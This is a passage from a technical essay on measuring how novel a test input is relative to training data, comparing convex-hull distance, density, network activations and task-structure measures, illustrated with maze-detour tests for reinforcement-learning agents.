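Yousefzadeh then scrambled the pixels of all the images, and separately replaced the images with random points. In both cases the test points also fell outside their hulls, but much farther out. This makes sense, because a test photograph of a horse resembles many training images and a random point resembles none. However, Yousefzadeh's figure of "orders of magnitude" for the gap with scrambled images looks too strong. A random point is typically about 4,080 units from the centre, and the average of 50,000 random training points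 lies very close to the centre. Since that average belongs to the hull, the random point can't be much more than 4,080 units from the hull, which is not far beyond the 3,500 of the farthest real image. The gap must be larger for typical images, but it is hardly a factor of a hundred.

So real test inputs tend to fall slightly outside the hull, and a tester might want to treat such inputs as familiar. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes an enlarged hull, with a margin around the ordinary one, as a response to Balestriero and colleagues' result. *Everything all at once* (2025), on the health effects of pesticide mixtures, uses a ratio that Antonelli and Zigler proposed. When an analyst shifts an observed data point to a hypothetical new position, the ratio is the new position's distance from the hull divided by the length of the shift. Antonelli and Zigler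 treat a ratio below 0.1 as minimal extrapolation.

Applying such a threshold to mazes would be a mistake. If we reach the missing five-by-five layout by changing one cell of a training layout, the shift has length 1 and ends 0.2 from the hull, so the ratio is 0.2. On an eleven-by-eleven grid, with every other layout in training, the same change gives a ratio of 1/11, or 0.09, which counts as minimal. The ratio falls below the threshold only because the grid is larger, whether or not the changed cell is on the agent's route.

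### When a step outside is safe

Whether a system can safely treat slightly unfamiliar inputs as familiar depends on what it has to compute from them. If the right answer changes gradually with the input, a small step outside the familiar region should do little harm. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) makes this precise for one class of functions. Its training inputs are spread evenly through a cube, with every coordinate between −1 and 1, and its test inputs can lie anywhere in a larger box. "Extrapolation" here means leaving the region that the training inputs came from, whereas a new point in Balestriero and colleagues' sense can be outside the hull without leaving that region.

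The usual bound on error in such a situation is the error on familiar inputs plus a penalty for the difference between the training and test distributions. More training data reduces the error on familiar inputs but not the penalty. Adcock and colleagues prove that for holomorphic functions, the error also shrinks towards zero as the training data grow, wherever in the larger box the test inputs lie. Roughly, a holomorphic function has no kinks or jumps, and its values in one small region determine its values everywhere else.

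The proof also gives a limit on how far one can go. If the box is ω times as wide as the cube in every direction, the main condition is

(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) · B < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1).

B adds up how rough the function is in each of its coordinates, and ε is the limit on roughness. With m training examples, the error shrinks roughly like m^(1 − 1/p), where p is between 0 and 1. For the error to shrink like 1/m, p must be 1/2. B must then be below about 36% of ε for a box 10% wider than the cube, and below 2% of ε for a box twice as wide as the cube. The required smoothness therefore increases very quickly as the box widens.

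Extrapolation is "stable" if small errors in the training region do not grow greatly outside it. With a single input variable, they can. If we fit a polynomial of degree 20 between −1 and 1 and use it at 1.1, the known bound allows errors to grow by a factor of about 140,000. Learning in one dimension can be very fast, but preventing this growth makes it much slower. With many variables, learning is already slow, so ensuring stability slows it comparatively little. Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality".

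They acknowledge that holomorphy is a strong assumption and that the networks in their proofs are handcrafted and do no better than polynomials. The result is also hard to apply to detours for a more basic reason. When a robot arm reaches round a post to pick up a cup, moving the post slightly to the left changes the best movement slightly, and a theorem about smooth functions may well apply. But at some position of the post, going round the other side becomes shorter, and the best movement jumps to that side, as it does in a detour. The theory gives grounds for confidence about small adjustments to a familiar route but not about switching to another, which is what a blocked-path test is meant to examine.

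### One wall in two places

A small maze makes it possible to compare the measures. Here S is the start, G the goal, # a wall and a dot an open cell:

```
S . . . G
. # # # .
. # . # .
. # # # .
. . . . .
```

The agent's usual route runs along the top row and takes 4 steps. The way round the bottom takes 12. The cell in the middle of the grid is open, but walls surround it, so the agent can never reach it.

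Now we add one wall to the original maze. Putting it in the middle of the grid gives the centre maze, which has the same routes as before. Putting it in the middle of the top row gives the corridor maze, where the usual route is closed and the agent has to take the long way round. Each maze differs from the original by one cell. The table compares them under three training sets, all of which include the original maze.

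| | Centre maze | Corridor maze |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 4 steps, unchanged | 12 steps |
| Cells that differ from the nearest training maze | 1 | 1 |
| Distance to hull, if training had all layouts except these two | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Distance to hull, if training had all layouts with an open top row, except the centre maze | 0.22 | 1 |
| Distance to hull, if training had all layouts with an open top row and an open centre | 1 | 1 |

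The distance to the nearest training maze is the easiest measure to explain and compute, but it is useless here because it is 1 for both mazes under all three training sets. It counts the walls that differ and ignores where they are. The measure has other problems with photographs. Yousefzadeh found that the nearest training image is usually much farther away than the hull, and that it tends to differ from the test image in ways that have little to do with the object in the picture. Yousefzadeh also points out that moving a cat to another part of the picture or changing the background can cover a large distance in pixel space. Similarly, shifting a picture of a maze sideways by one pixel changes many pixels but doesn't change the route.

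Distance to the hull does better under the second training set. The top row was open in every training maze, so all the training mazes lie in a flat space where the five numbers for the top row are 0. The corridor maze lies outside that space. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses "hyperpolation" only for going outside such a space, and predicts that points there will be even more unlike the training data than points that are outside the hull but still in the flat space.

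These numbers follow a simple rule. If training included every layout except those with a particular combination of k cells, a maze with that combination lies 1/√k from the hull. A wall in a cell that was always open gives a distance of 1. Two walls that had each occurred, but never together, give 0.71. A layout that is new only as a whole gives 0.2 on this grid. The distance is therefore larger when the new combination involves fewer cells. But real training sets contain only a tiny share of the possible layouts, so many combinations are missing at once and the distance is harder to interpret.

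The last row of the table shows that the measure doesn't distinguish walls that require a detour from walls that don't. If the centre was also open in every training maze, a wall there is just as new as a wall in the corridor, and both mazes are at distance 1, but the agent has to change its route in only one of them.

Estimated density is the remaining candidate. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) uses "interpolation" for predictions in regions where the training data are dense enough, which differs from the geometric sense. Density can reveal gaps inside the hull. If training included walls only at 2 and at 90 steps from the start, a wall at 45 steps is inside the hull but far from anything the agent has practised. *Everything all at once* makes the same point about pesticides, that parts of the hull may contain little or no data.

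Developers have to estimate the density of photographs, which is difficult in thousands of dimensions, but they often know the program that generated their mazes and can calculate the density from it. Suppose the program puts a wall in each cell with probability 0.3, independently of the other cells. The centre maze and the corridor maze each have nine walls and sixteen open cells, so both have a probability of 0.3⁹ × 0.7¹⁶, or about 1 in 15 million, and density does not distinguish them either.

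A far more useful number is the probability that the same program closes the usual route. It does so when it puts a wall in at least one of the three cells between start and goal, which has probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. An agent trained on these mazes has met a closed top row in about two thirds of them, even if it has never met this particular layout. To calculate 66% instead of 1 in 15 million, the tester had to know which cells matter for the route, and the list of 25 zeros and ones does not contain that information.

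A two-dimensional plot of the inputs can mislead testers about whether a sample lies outside the rest of the data. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common methods for reducing data to two dimensions to the corners of a cube, where every point lies outside the hull of the others, and many of the corners appeared to be surrounded. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review of models of atoms and molecules, warns of the opposite mistake, in which a familiar sample appears to lie outside.

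### What the detour then rules out

If a tester has shown only that the blocked maze was a new input, a successful detour rules out exact copying but leaves almost every other rival explanation as plausible as before.

Rules that rely on similarity can still work on new inputs, for instance. Yousefzadeh mentions earlier work with Huang in which a very simple method identified more than 98.5% of MNIST's test digits. It reduced each image to 100 numbers and compared its distances to ten hulls, one for the training images of each digit. The method only measured closeness to training examples, yet it correctly identified nearly all the test images, which all lie outside the hull of the training set in pixel space. A lookup baseline, which copies the action taken in the most similar training situation, can likewise act correctly in a maze that was not in its training data. A cached policy with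 an entry for "wall ahead" can too, if the agent recognises the wall.

A greater distance doesn't necessarily make the test harder. Swapping the colours of the walls and floor changes almost every pixel, but an agent that responds only to shapes can treat the result as familiar, as it could the blue wall. If another agent fails, the tester may learn only that it mistook the walls for floor.

Comparing inputs is still useful, mainly because it can expose a bad test. If a search for the nearest training mazes finds one with the same corridor closed, the agent has probably practised the detour, and the tester should choose another obstacle. Finding no such maze is weaker evidence that the detour is new, since the agent may have practised the same detour in a maze that looked quite different.

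## Measuring novelty in the model's internal representations

An agent that solves mazes well has to respond to some cells and can ignore others. If its network's internal representations reflect this difference, a tester could use them to measure novelty instead of deciding by hand which cells matter. An obstacle would then count as new if the representation of the blocked maze is far from those of the training situations, whatever the pixels look like.

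The tester runs the network on the training mazes and the blocked maze, records the activations at some layer as a list of numbers for each maze, and compares the blocked maze's list with the others. If the network encodes only the shape of the maze, swapping the colours of walls and floor hardly changes the representation. In the five-by-five maze with the sealed centre, a wall in the centre might not change it much either, while a wall in the top corridor changes it a lot.

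Measuring novelty in the model's internal representations also suits direct fit, which Hasson and colleagues describe as prediction from similar examples in a network's embedding space. But the tester has to choose a layer and a measure of distance, and both choices can change whether the obstacle counts as new.

### The hull of the activations

Balestriero and colleagues expected this proposal and tested it with the convex hull. They used ResNet18, a standard image network that turns each picture into 512 numbers before it assigns a class. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. For comparison, they repeated this with a ResNet18 whose weights were still random, and with a random linear projection of the pixels. The table gives these shares.

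| Encoding | Coordinates | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained ResNet18 | 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| Pretrained ResNet18 | 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |
| Untrained ResNet18 | 10 | 94% | 88% | 91% |
| Untrained ResNet18 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Random projection | 10 | 83% | 89% | 81% |
| Random projection | 30 | 0% | 15% | 22% |

The shares could not be higher with all 512 coordinates. A point that is a weighted average of training points in 512 coordinates is the same weighted average in any 30 of them, so dropping coordinates can bring a point into the hull but cannot push one out. The 14% for MNIST is uncertain, with a reported spread of ±12 percentage points. The network was pretrained on ImageNet photographs, not digits, so only the ImageNet column gives results for the kind of picture it was trained on.

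The comparison with the untrained network is a bigger problem for using the hull to study the network. Training turned a useless network into a good classifier but barely changed the share of test images inside the hull. That share depended almost entirely on the number of coordinates.

### Fewer dimensions, more interpolation

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that a layer's activity varies in far fewer ways than it has units, and that we should look for the hull in that smaller space. In the simplest example, two units each respond most strongly to their own position on a line and less to positions farther away. As the position changes, the pair of activations traces a curve. A position between two training positions is inside the hull when described by its place on the line, but outside when described by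 the two activations, because the curve departs from the straight segment between the training points.

To find the smaller space, Bonnasse-Gahot froze networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed the 128 activations into a bottleneck of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructed them. If the frozen network classified equally well from the reconstructed activations, the bottleneck had kept the information required for classification. Eight numbers were enough, and sometimes four were. Nearly all test images fell inside the hull of the training images when the bottleneck had up to eight numbers, and about half did when it had sixteen.

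The method is sensible, and it recovered the right number of dimensions on artificial data where that number was known. But the hull figures are less impressive than they look. If we extend the trend in the Gaussian simulations that Ruis reproduced, a new point has an even chance of falling inside the hull with about 500 training points in eight dimensions and some tens of thousands in sixteen. These training sets contain about 50,000 images, so a Gaussian sample of the same size would also have nearly all new points inside its hull in eight dimensions and something like half in sixteen.

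So the two results are compatible. Both show that with this much data, new points mostly fall inside the hull in about ten dimensions and mostly outside it in thirty. This is nearly as true of an untrained network as of a good one. The networks were frozen, so attaching an autoencoder did not make them start to interpolate.

Bonnasse-Gahot's other finding is more useful to a tester. In the sixteen-dimensional space, half the test images were inside the hull and half outside, so hull membership could be compared with distance to the nearest training image as a predictor of correct classification. Distance was the main predictor, and hull membership was unreliable. In the original 128 dimensions, images closer to the training data were also more often classified correctly, and this effect was stronger in the better networks. The exception was a group of poorly performing networks on CIFAR-10,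 for some measures of distance.

I would be cautious about the size of this effect. One of the distances is to the nearest training image of the correct class, so it should predict a correct answer almost by construction. A badly drawn 4 is also both far from other 4s and hard to read, so distance may partly measure difficulty. Still, the finding suggests looking for the failures that direct fit predicts among inputs whose representations are far from those of the training data, where such failures should be more common.

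A system that has learned the exact rule need not do worse on inputs far from its training data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a ripple pattern whose spacing changes with distance from the centre. A model that recovers the rule can settle 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone, yet uncertainty estimates based on distance rate those same queries as the most doubtful. This mismatch is a defect in a tool for predicting errors, but it is useful in a blocked-path test, because success where similarity predicts failure counts against similarity as the explanation.

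### Different coordinates, different verdict

How far an input lies from the training data depends on how the input is represented. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 units to output sin(x) for x between −π and π, which is one full period, then tested it between π and 3π. Inside the training range, its average error was 0.3% of the average size of the true values. Outside that range, it was 155.9%. An identical network given (sin x, cos x) instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges.

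This is because sine and cosine repeat every 2π. The test input x = 3π/2 and the training input x = −π/2 both become (−1, 0). All the test inputs, though far from the training data in x, land on a circle of (sin x, cos x) points that the training range already covers.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the second network had to output sin x and received sin x as one of its inputs. The researchers, not the network, found the helpful coordinates. But every hidden layer also represents the input in new coordinates, and a layer could bring a new maze close to old ones in the same way.

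A redescription can also discard something that matters. Aguilar and colleagues compared the sine with a polynomial that imitates it near zero:

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

The sine and the polynomial differ by less than 0.01 over the training range, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is nearly 800. If the true function is the polynomial rather than the sine, the error of the same predictions rises from 0.3% to 99.8%. The pair (sin x, cos x) is the same in every period, so a network given only this pair could not follow the polynomial there.

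Noisy training data may not reveal which description is right. Suppose two functions typically differ by ε over the training range, the noise has standard deviation σ, and there are n examples. Aguilar and colleagues prove that any method of choosing between the functions has, for at least one of them, a chance of being right of no more than

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With ε = 0.001, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, that is 69%. Good performance in training is therefore weak evidence that a representation has kept what the test will require.

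Density has a similar problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that relabelling continuous data can change which points count as rare, even if the relabelling loses no information. For example, suppose the position x of a wall along a corridor lies between 0 and 1, and its density in training is 2x. A wall at 0.9 has density 1.8 and a wall at 0.1 has density 0.2, so the wall at 0.1 looks like the unusual one. Now record z = x⁴ instead. Anyone can recover x from z, but the density becomes

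p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx| = 2x / 4x³ = 1 / 2x².

Suppose a wall's position x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that a wall at 0.9 has density 1.8 and a wall at 0.1 has density 0.2. If we record x⁴ instead of x, the same two walls have densities of about 0.6 and 50, and the wall at 0.9 becomes the unusual one. If we record x², every position has density 1 and none is unusual. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, a change of coordinates like these can make almost any distribution uniform, or give points whatever densities we choose. A better density estimate doesn't help, because their argument already assumes a perfect one.

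Admittedly, nobody would record the fourth power of a wall's position. Le Lan and Dinh do not claim that all descriptions are equally good; they ask people who use density to state the prior knowledge behind their choice. A network's activations, however, often have no natural description. We can multiply the activation of one unit in the last hidden layer by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100. The network's outputs stay exactly the same, but this unit now dominates the distances between activations.

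The probability of an event does not depend on how we encode the mazes. If a program closes the usual route in 66% of its mazes, that figure is the same under any encoding.

Another way to choose coordinates is to ask which training examples actually pushed the network towards its answer. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, start from a theorem by Domingos. It writes a trained model's output for a new input as its output before training plus a contribution from each training example. The size of each contribution depends partly on

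K(x, xₙ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xₙ),

which is large if a small adjustment of the model's parameters would change its outputs for x and xₙ in similar ways. Inputs that look nothing alike can be close by this measure. Guo and colleagues extend the theorem to the training methods that people use in practice.

The formula would also apply to a network that had learned to search for routes, provided that it was trained in the same way, so the formula doesn't show that all trained networks merely retrieve answers from similar examples. "It retrieves", in this sense, is compatible with every result of a blocked-path test and therefore can't serve as a rival explanation.

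### New as a whole, familiar in every part

So far, a single point has represented the whole maze. A convolutional network applies the same filters to each small patch of the maze, so a layout can be new as a whole even if all its patches resemble ones in the training data.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) shows how much new material can come from familiar patches. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. If it met its training objective perfectly, it could only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli attribute the new images that models produce to two limits of convolutional networks: each output pixel depends only on nearby pixels, and the network treats all positions alike. In the best possible model with exactly these limits, each pixel of the final image matches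 the centre of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings, so the image is a mosaic of training patches.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses three-by-three-pixel patches. The system can then generate any black-and-white image in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. The number of such images grows exponentially with image size.

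Kamb and Ganguli could predict individual images after adjusting the patch size in their theory to the trained networks. When the theory and the networks started from the same noise, the median r², the share of variation that the predictions explained, was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best network on each of four datasets. For a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, it was only 0.77, though still above the 0.48 reached by a theory of pure memorisation. The patch theory thus explains purely convolutional networks very well, but networks that use attention only partly. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) also found a bias towards local patches across image diffusion models.

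Mazes look much more familiar when they are compared by patch instead of by whole layout. A three-by-three patch of open and walled cells has only 512 possible patterns, while a five-by-five maze has more than 33 million. A sample of 100,000 mazes from the program that puts a wall in each cell with probability 0.3 covers at most 0.3% of the possible layouts, but even the rarest patch, a solid block of nine walls, appears in it about 18 times. At least 99.7% of layouts are therefore new, even though every patch in them has already appeared in the sample.

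The agent may still handle the new layout incorrectly. Kamb and Ganguli's networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs. In the last steps of generation, each pixel depended on a region less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image could become a leg regardless of how many legs were elsewhere. Similarly, a maze agent that looked once at the patch around it would fail to account for a wall twenty cells away.

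Filling in dead ends and spreading a signal outwards from the goal both solve a maze by repeating a step that involves only a cell and its neighbours. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban extends its planned routes in much the same way, using small filters. Familiar patches therefore show that the agent could have practised the steps, but not whether it had practised the combination that leads round the new wall.

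### Recognised or overlooked

Suppose the agent that practised with grey walls meets a blue one, and its representation of the blocked maze is almost identical to one from training. The network may encode blue walls just as it encodes grey ones, in which case the match is a training maze where that corridor was closed. Or it may not respond to blue at all, in which case the match is a training maze where the corridor was open. The distance to the nearest training representation is close to zero in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the network has detected the obstacle.

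*The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) describes ignoring task-irrelevant features as one of the strengths of classification networks, but notes that the same tendency, called "feature collapse", makes it hard to detect unfamiliar inputs from activations. This matters because the test may depend entirely on a feature that was irrelevant throughout training.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show the collapse in two dimensions. They trained a network to separate two clusters of points in a plane, and the network squashed the plane into a line. A point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. They then tested whether two methods could distinguish everyday photographs, which the networks had learned to classify, from pictures of house numbers, which they had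 not. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one; 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. One method scored 0.498 and the other 0.876, although both classified the familiar photographs with about 94% accuracy.

Both methods scored about 0.96 when van Amersfoort and colleagues required the network to roughly preserve distances, so that inputs that were far apart could not end up with the same representation. The constrained networks also had a different architecture, which may account for some of the gain. For mazes, this constraint partly defeats the purpose of looking inside the network, which was to get away from irrelevant differences between pictures. A network that must preserve distances between pictures has to treat a change of wall colour or a wall in an irrelevant corner as a real difference.

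The problem also occurs with real images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and its representations of the two overlapped so much that a distance-based detector scored 0.537. With larger networks trained on ImageNet, they gave a linear classifier representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples, but even with them the classifier could not fully separate the harder sets. Selecting only the most useful directions in the representation improved the distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image were worse for others, so a tester who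 doesn't know which feature of an obstacle will matter can't know which directions to measure.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes the resulting errors as consistent. Detectors that use only familiar features keep missing anomalies if the encoding does not capture their unusual features. A low novelty score is therefore least reliable for the most unusual obstacles.

A tester can start by finding the training mazes whose activations are closest to those for the blocked maze. If the same corridor was closed in nearly all of them, the network has probably recognised the wall. This check is easy to run, but it isn't proof. The activations may contain a trace of the wall that has no effect on the agent's moves, or one that determines the next move but is too small to show up in the distance.

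Behaviour is better evidence. If the agent turns out of the corridor before it reaches the blue wall, and doesn't do so when the corridor is open, something in the network responded to the wall. Only the first attempt counts, as in Tolman and Honzik's maze, because on later attempts the agent could be responding to an earlier collision.

The tester can also intervene on the representation by running the agent in the open maze, replacing part of its activations with the corresponding part from the blocked maze, and checking whether it now makes the detour. If it does, that part carries the information about the wall to the agent's choice. Replacing all the activations in the last layer would prove nothing, because the action depends entirely on them.

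### What success rules out at each layer

A failed detour is especially hard to interpret if the representation looks familiar. The agent may have been trying to reach the exit without a usable encoding of the wall. Repeating the test with a grey wall would show whether this caused the failure.

If the agent makes the detour on its first attempt, it has not overlooked the wall. But if its representation of the maze matches those of training mazes where the same corridor was closed, a stored response to closed corridors explains the detour well, and the detour is little evidence of a goal. If the representation is far from those of the training mazes, the detour is stronger evidence of a goal, but it only weakens explanations that depend on similarity at that layer.

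A lookup baseline can directly test whether the agent is only copying what it did in the most similar training situation. The baseline finds the training situation whose activations are closest to the current ones and repeats the action taken there. If the baseline walks into the wall and the agent goes round it, the agent is doing more than copying its nearest neighbour in that representation.

The result will depend on the layer. Early layers represent something close to the raw pixels, so the baseline has the same problems there as when it compares inputs. In the last hidden layer, the activations may mainly reflect what the agent is about to do. An agent that has just planned a completely new route may have nearly the same activations there as one that is turning back from a practised dead end, because both are about to turn left. The baseline will then copy the right action, but only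 because the network has already computed it.

Running the baseline on several layers is therefore better than relying on one. If the baseline makes the detour using an early layer, similarity to training is enough to explain the behaviour. If it succeeds only with late layers, the network has probably computed something between the early and late layers, which could be a search for a route or a method such as filling in dead ends.

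## Measuring novelty in the structure of the task

Whether an obstacle counts as new in a network's activations depends partly on which layer the tester looks at. Comparing task structure avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the network. The tester lists the start, goal, layout and rules of the blocked maze and checks which of them the agent met in training. A blue wall and a grey wall in the same place count as the same obstacle unless colour affects the rules.

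Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them for what they do, already has a notation for this. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a collection of related tasks as a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, rewards and a distribution of starting states. The contextual version adds a context c, which determines everything except the available actions. For a maze, it could be

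c = (start, goal, walls, size, rules).

The test contexts come from a different set than the training contexts. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) still uses this scheme, with contexts defined by physical factors such as gravity and friction that the agent can't observe directly.

A context stays fixed for a whole run. If an experimenter closes a corridor halfway through, the context has to include the closure as a timed event, such as "wall in cell 7 from step 10 onwards". An agent may have practised in thousands of mazes with walls in place from the start and never have met a wall that appears mid-run. Kirk and colleagues also require the test to be "zero-shot", with no further training on the test tasks. They do allow the agent to use what it learns earlier in the same run, so it can bump into the wall, turn back and still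 pass.

Many environments don't expose their factors. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, a random seed determines each level, and the usual protocol trains an agent on 200 seeds and tests it on the full range. A seed is a context too, but a researcher who knows that seed 4,017 is new still doesn't know whether its closed corridor is new. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 21 rely on such seeds at least in part. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining generated levels with factors that the researcher can set. Otherwise, someone has to label the generated levels to find out what is new in them.

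### Four grades of newness

Suppose an agent has trained in mazes where a long corridor leads to either a north exit or a south exit. In training, the corridor had a wall at 2, 5 or 9 steps from the start. The walls at 2 and 5 steps occurred with both exits, but the wall at 9 steps only with the south exit. A test can then be new in four ways:

- **A new combination of familiar values:** the wall is at 9 steps and the goal is the north exit.
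- **A value between familiar ones:** the wall is at 4 steps.
- **A value beyond familiar ones:** the wall is at 12 steps.
- **A new kind of rule:** instead of a wall, there is a gate that lets the agent through in only one direction.

"Between" and "beyond" make sense only for factors with an order, such as distance or size. Exits and rules have no such order, so no exit counts as between the north and south exits, and no rule counts as between a wall and a one-way gate.

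Kirk and colleagues call the first case "combinatorial interpolation" and define it as a context that was not in training but lies inside the convex hull of the training contexts. Their example doesn't fit this definition. Training includes friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. The hull of these contexts is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, but the survey's examples of combinatorial interpolation, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), add up to only 1 and 1.4. It is better to use the survey's verbal description, in which training contained the values separately but not together. Under that description, a new combination can lie inside or outside the hull.

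The table gives the rival explanations that a successful detour counts against at each grade, and some that it leaves open.

| Grade | Counts against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New combination | A stored route for each practised task | Separate responses to the wall and to the exit |
| Value between | Responses stored for exact wall positions | Copying the response to the nearest practised position |
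| Value beyond | Responses that work only within the practised range | "Turn back when blocked", which works at any distance |
| New kind of rule | Responses that work only for walls | Trial and error, or a response that the developers built in |

Kirk and colleagues expect values between familiar ones to be the easiest of these cases, followed by new combinations, then values beyond the familiar range, and finally new values of an unordered factor, the closest case in their ranking to a new kind of rule. But a harder test is not always better evidence of a goal. A wall at 12 steps lies beyond the practised range, yet an agent with a simple habit of turning back at walls will still get round it. Moving a familiar block, as Tolman and Honzik did, can be more informative. A tester should therefore choose the level of difficulty at which the strongest rival explanation predicts that the agent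 will fail.

We learn very little when an agent fails a task that involves a new kind of rule. An agent that meets a one-way gate for the first time cannot predict how it works, even if its goal is to reach the exit. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard policy to generalise correctly to entirely unseen values without prior knowledge or some chance to adapt. The test is more useful if the agent can discover the rule with little effort but is unlikely to find the route by chance. For example, it might try once to go back through the gate, fail, and then take the only remaining route that never requires going back.

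A change in how often an obstacle occurs doesn't make it new. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses "extrapolation" to mean going outside the convex hull of the training environments, rather than that of individual inputs. Suppose two training environments differ only in how often the corridor is closed, 10% of runs in one and 20% in the other. An environment with 15% closures is inside the hull, while one with 40% is outside, because 40 = 3 × 20 − 2 × 10 requires a negative weight. The 40% environment therefore counts as extrapolation, even though the agent has already practised with the corridor closed.

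The tester also needs to know whether the developers generated extra training data. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) presents a method that approximates the environment's behaviour around one training context with linear functions, then uses the approximation to produce data for nearby contexts. The agent therefore trains on values that never occurred in the real environment. The approximation probably suits a small change in gravity better than a new wall, because blocking a corridor changes the environment abruptly.

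### Counting what is new

A maze with 10 possible starts, 10 goals and 20 positions for a single movable wall gives 10 × 10 × 20 = 2,000 tasks. If an agent trains on 500 of them, chosen so that every start, goal and wall position occurs at least once, the other 1,500 are new combinations of familiar elements. Including every element in training is a weak guarantee of coverage, since 20 well-chosen tasks would be enough to do it.

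The figure of 1,500 also overstates the number of useful tests. Suppose the usual route from each start to each goal passes through 3 of the 20 wall positions. Then only 300 of the 2,000 tasks require a detour, and if the selection is roughly random, about 225 of those are among the 1,500. In the rest of the 1,500, the wall is off the usual route, so the agent can reach the goal without changing its path.

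Even those 225 may contain little that is new to the agent. For example, a test might run from start 3 to goal 8 with the wall in position 14, when training included the same goal and wall from start 4, one cell away. After a step or two, the agent is in cells it has already crossed with the same wall and goal. A cached policy doesn't record where a run began, so from then on the agent can repeat the actions it learned.

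To rule out a cached policy that takes both the goal and the wall into account, the tester has to withhold whole pairs of goal and wall. Each of the 200 pairs occurs in 10 tasks, one for each start. If the 500 training tasks are chosen at random, the chance that they include none of a given pair's tasks is about 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, so only about 11 pairs are likely to be left out. It is better to withhold pairs deliberately. If the tester sets aside 50 pairs and all 500 of their tasks, the agent can still train on 500 of the remaining 1,500.

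### A measure for new combinations

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), Keysers, Schärli and colleagues devised a measure for this problem in language. They wanted test sentences that combined familiar elements in new ways. For example, a system could train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Who produced Inception?" They call the elements atoms and the combinations compounds.

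The measure starts from the Chernoff coefficient, which compares two distributions:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α).

Here pₖ is the share of element or combination k in training, qₖ is its share in the test, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The divergence is 1 minus the coefficient. Keysers and colleagues use α = 0.5 for atoms. For compounds they use α = 0.1, because they care more about whether a combination occurred in training than about how often it did.

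Suppose a task has two wall positions, left and right, and two exits, north and south. Half of the training runs pair the left wall with the north exit, and the other half pair the right wall with the south exit. The test uses the other two pairings equally often. Each wall position and each exit is as common in training as in the test, so the atom divergence is 0. No pairing occurs in both, so the compound divergence is 1.

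Now suppose that the test pairings made up 10% of training, 5% each. Then

C₀.₁ = 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.79,

and the compound divergence falls from 1 to about 0.21. This is reasonable, since the agent has practised the test pairings in one run out of ten. With α = 0.5, the divergence would still be 0.68.

Keysers and colleagues applied the measure to a collection of 239,357 questions that networks had to translate into database queries. When they divided the questions at random, three kinds of network translated 97% to 99% of the test questions correctly. When they made the compound divergence as large as possible, about 0.7, while keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02, accuracy fell to between 15% and 19%. The networks date from 2019, so the low scores are little evidence of what current systems can do.

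Other researchers have adapted the method. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) also requires every atom to occur at least once in training, as in the 2,000-task example. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applies the measure to video clips labelled with 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes, which pair up much like the starts and goals in a table.

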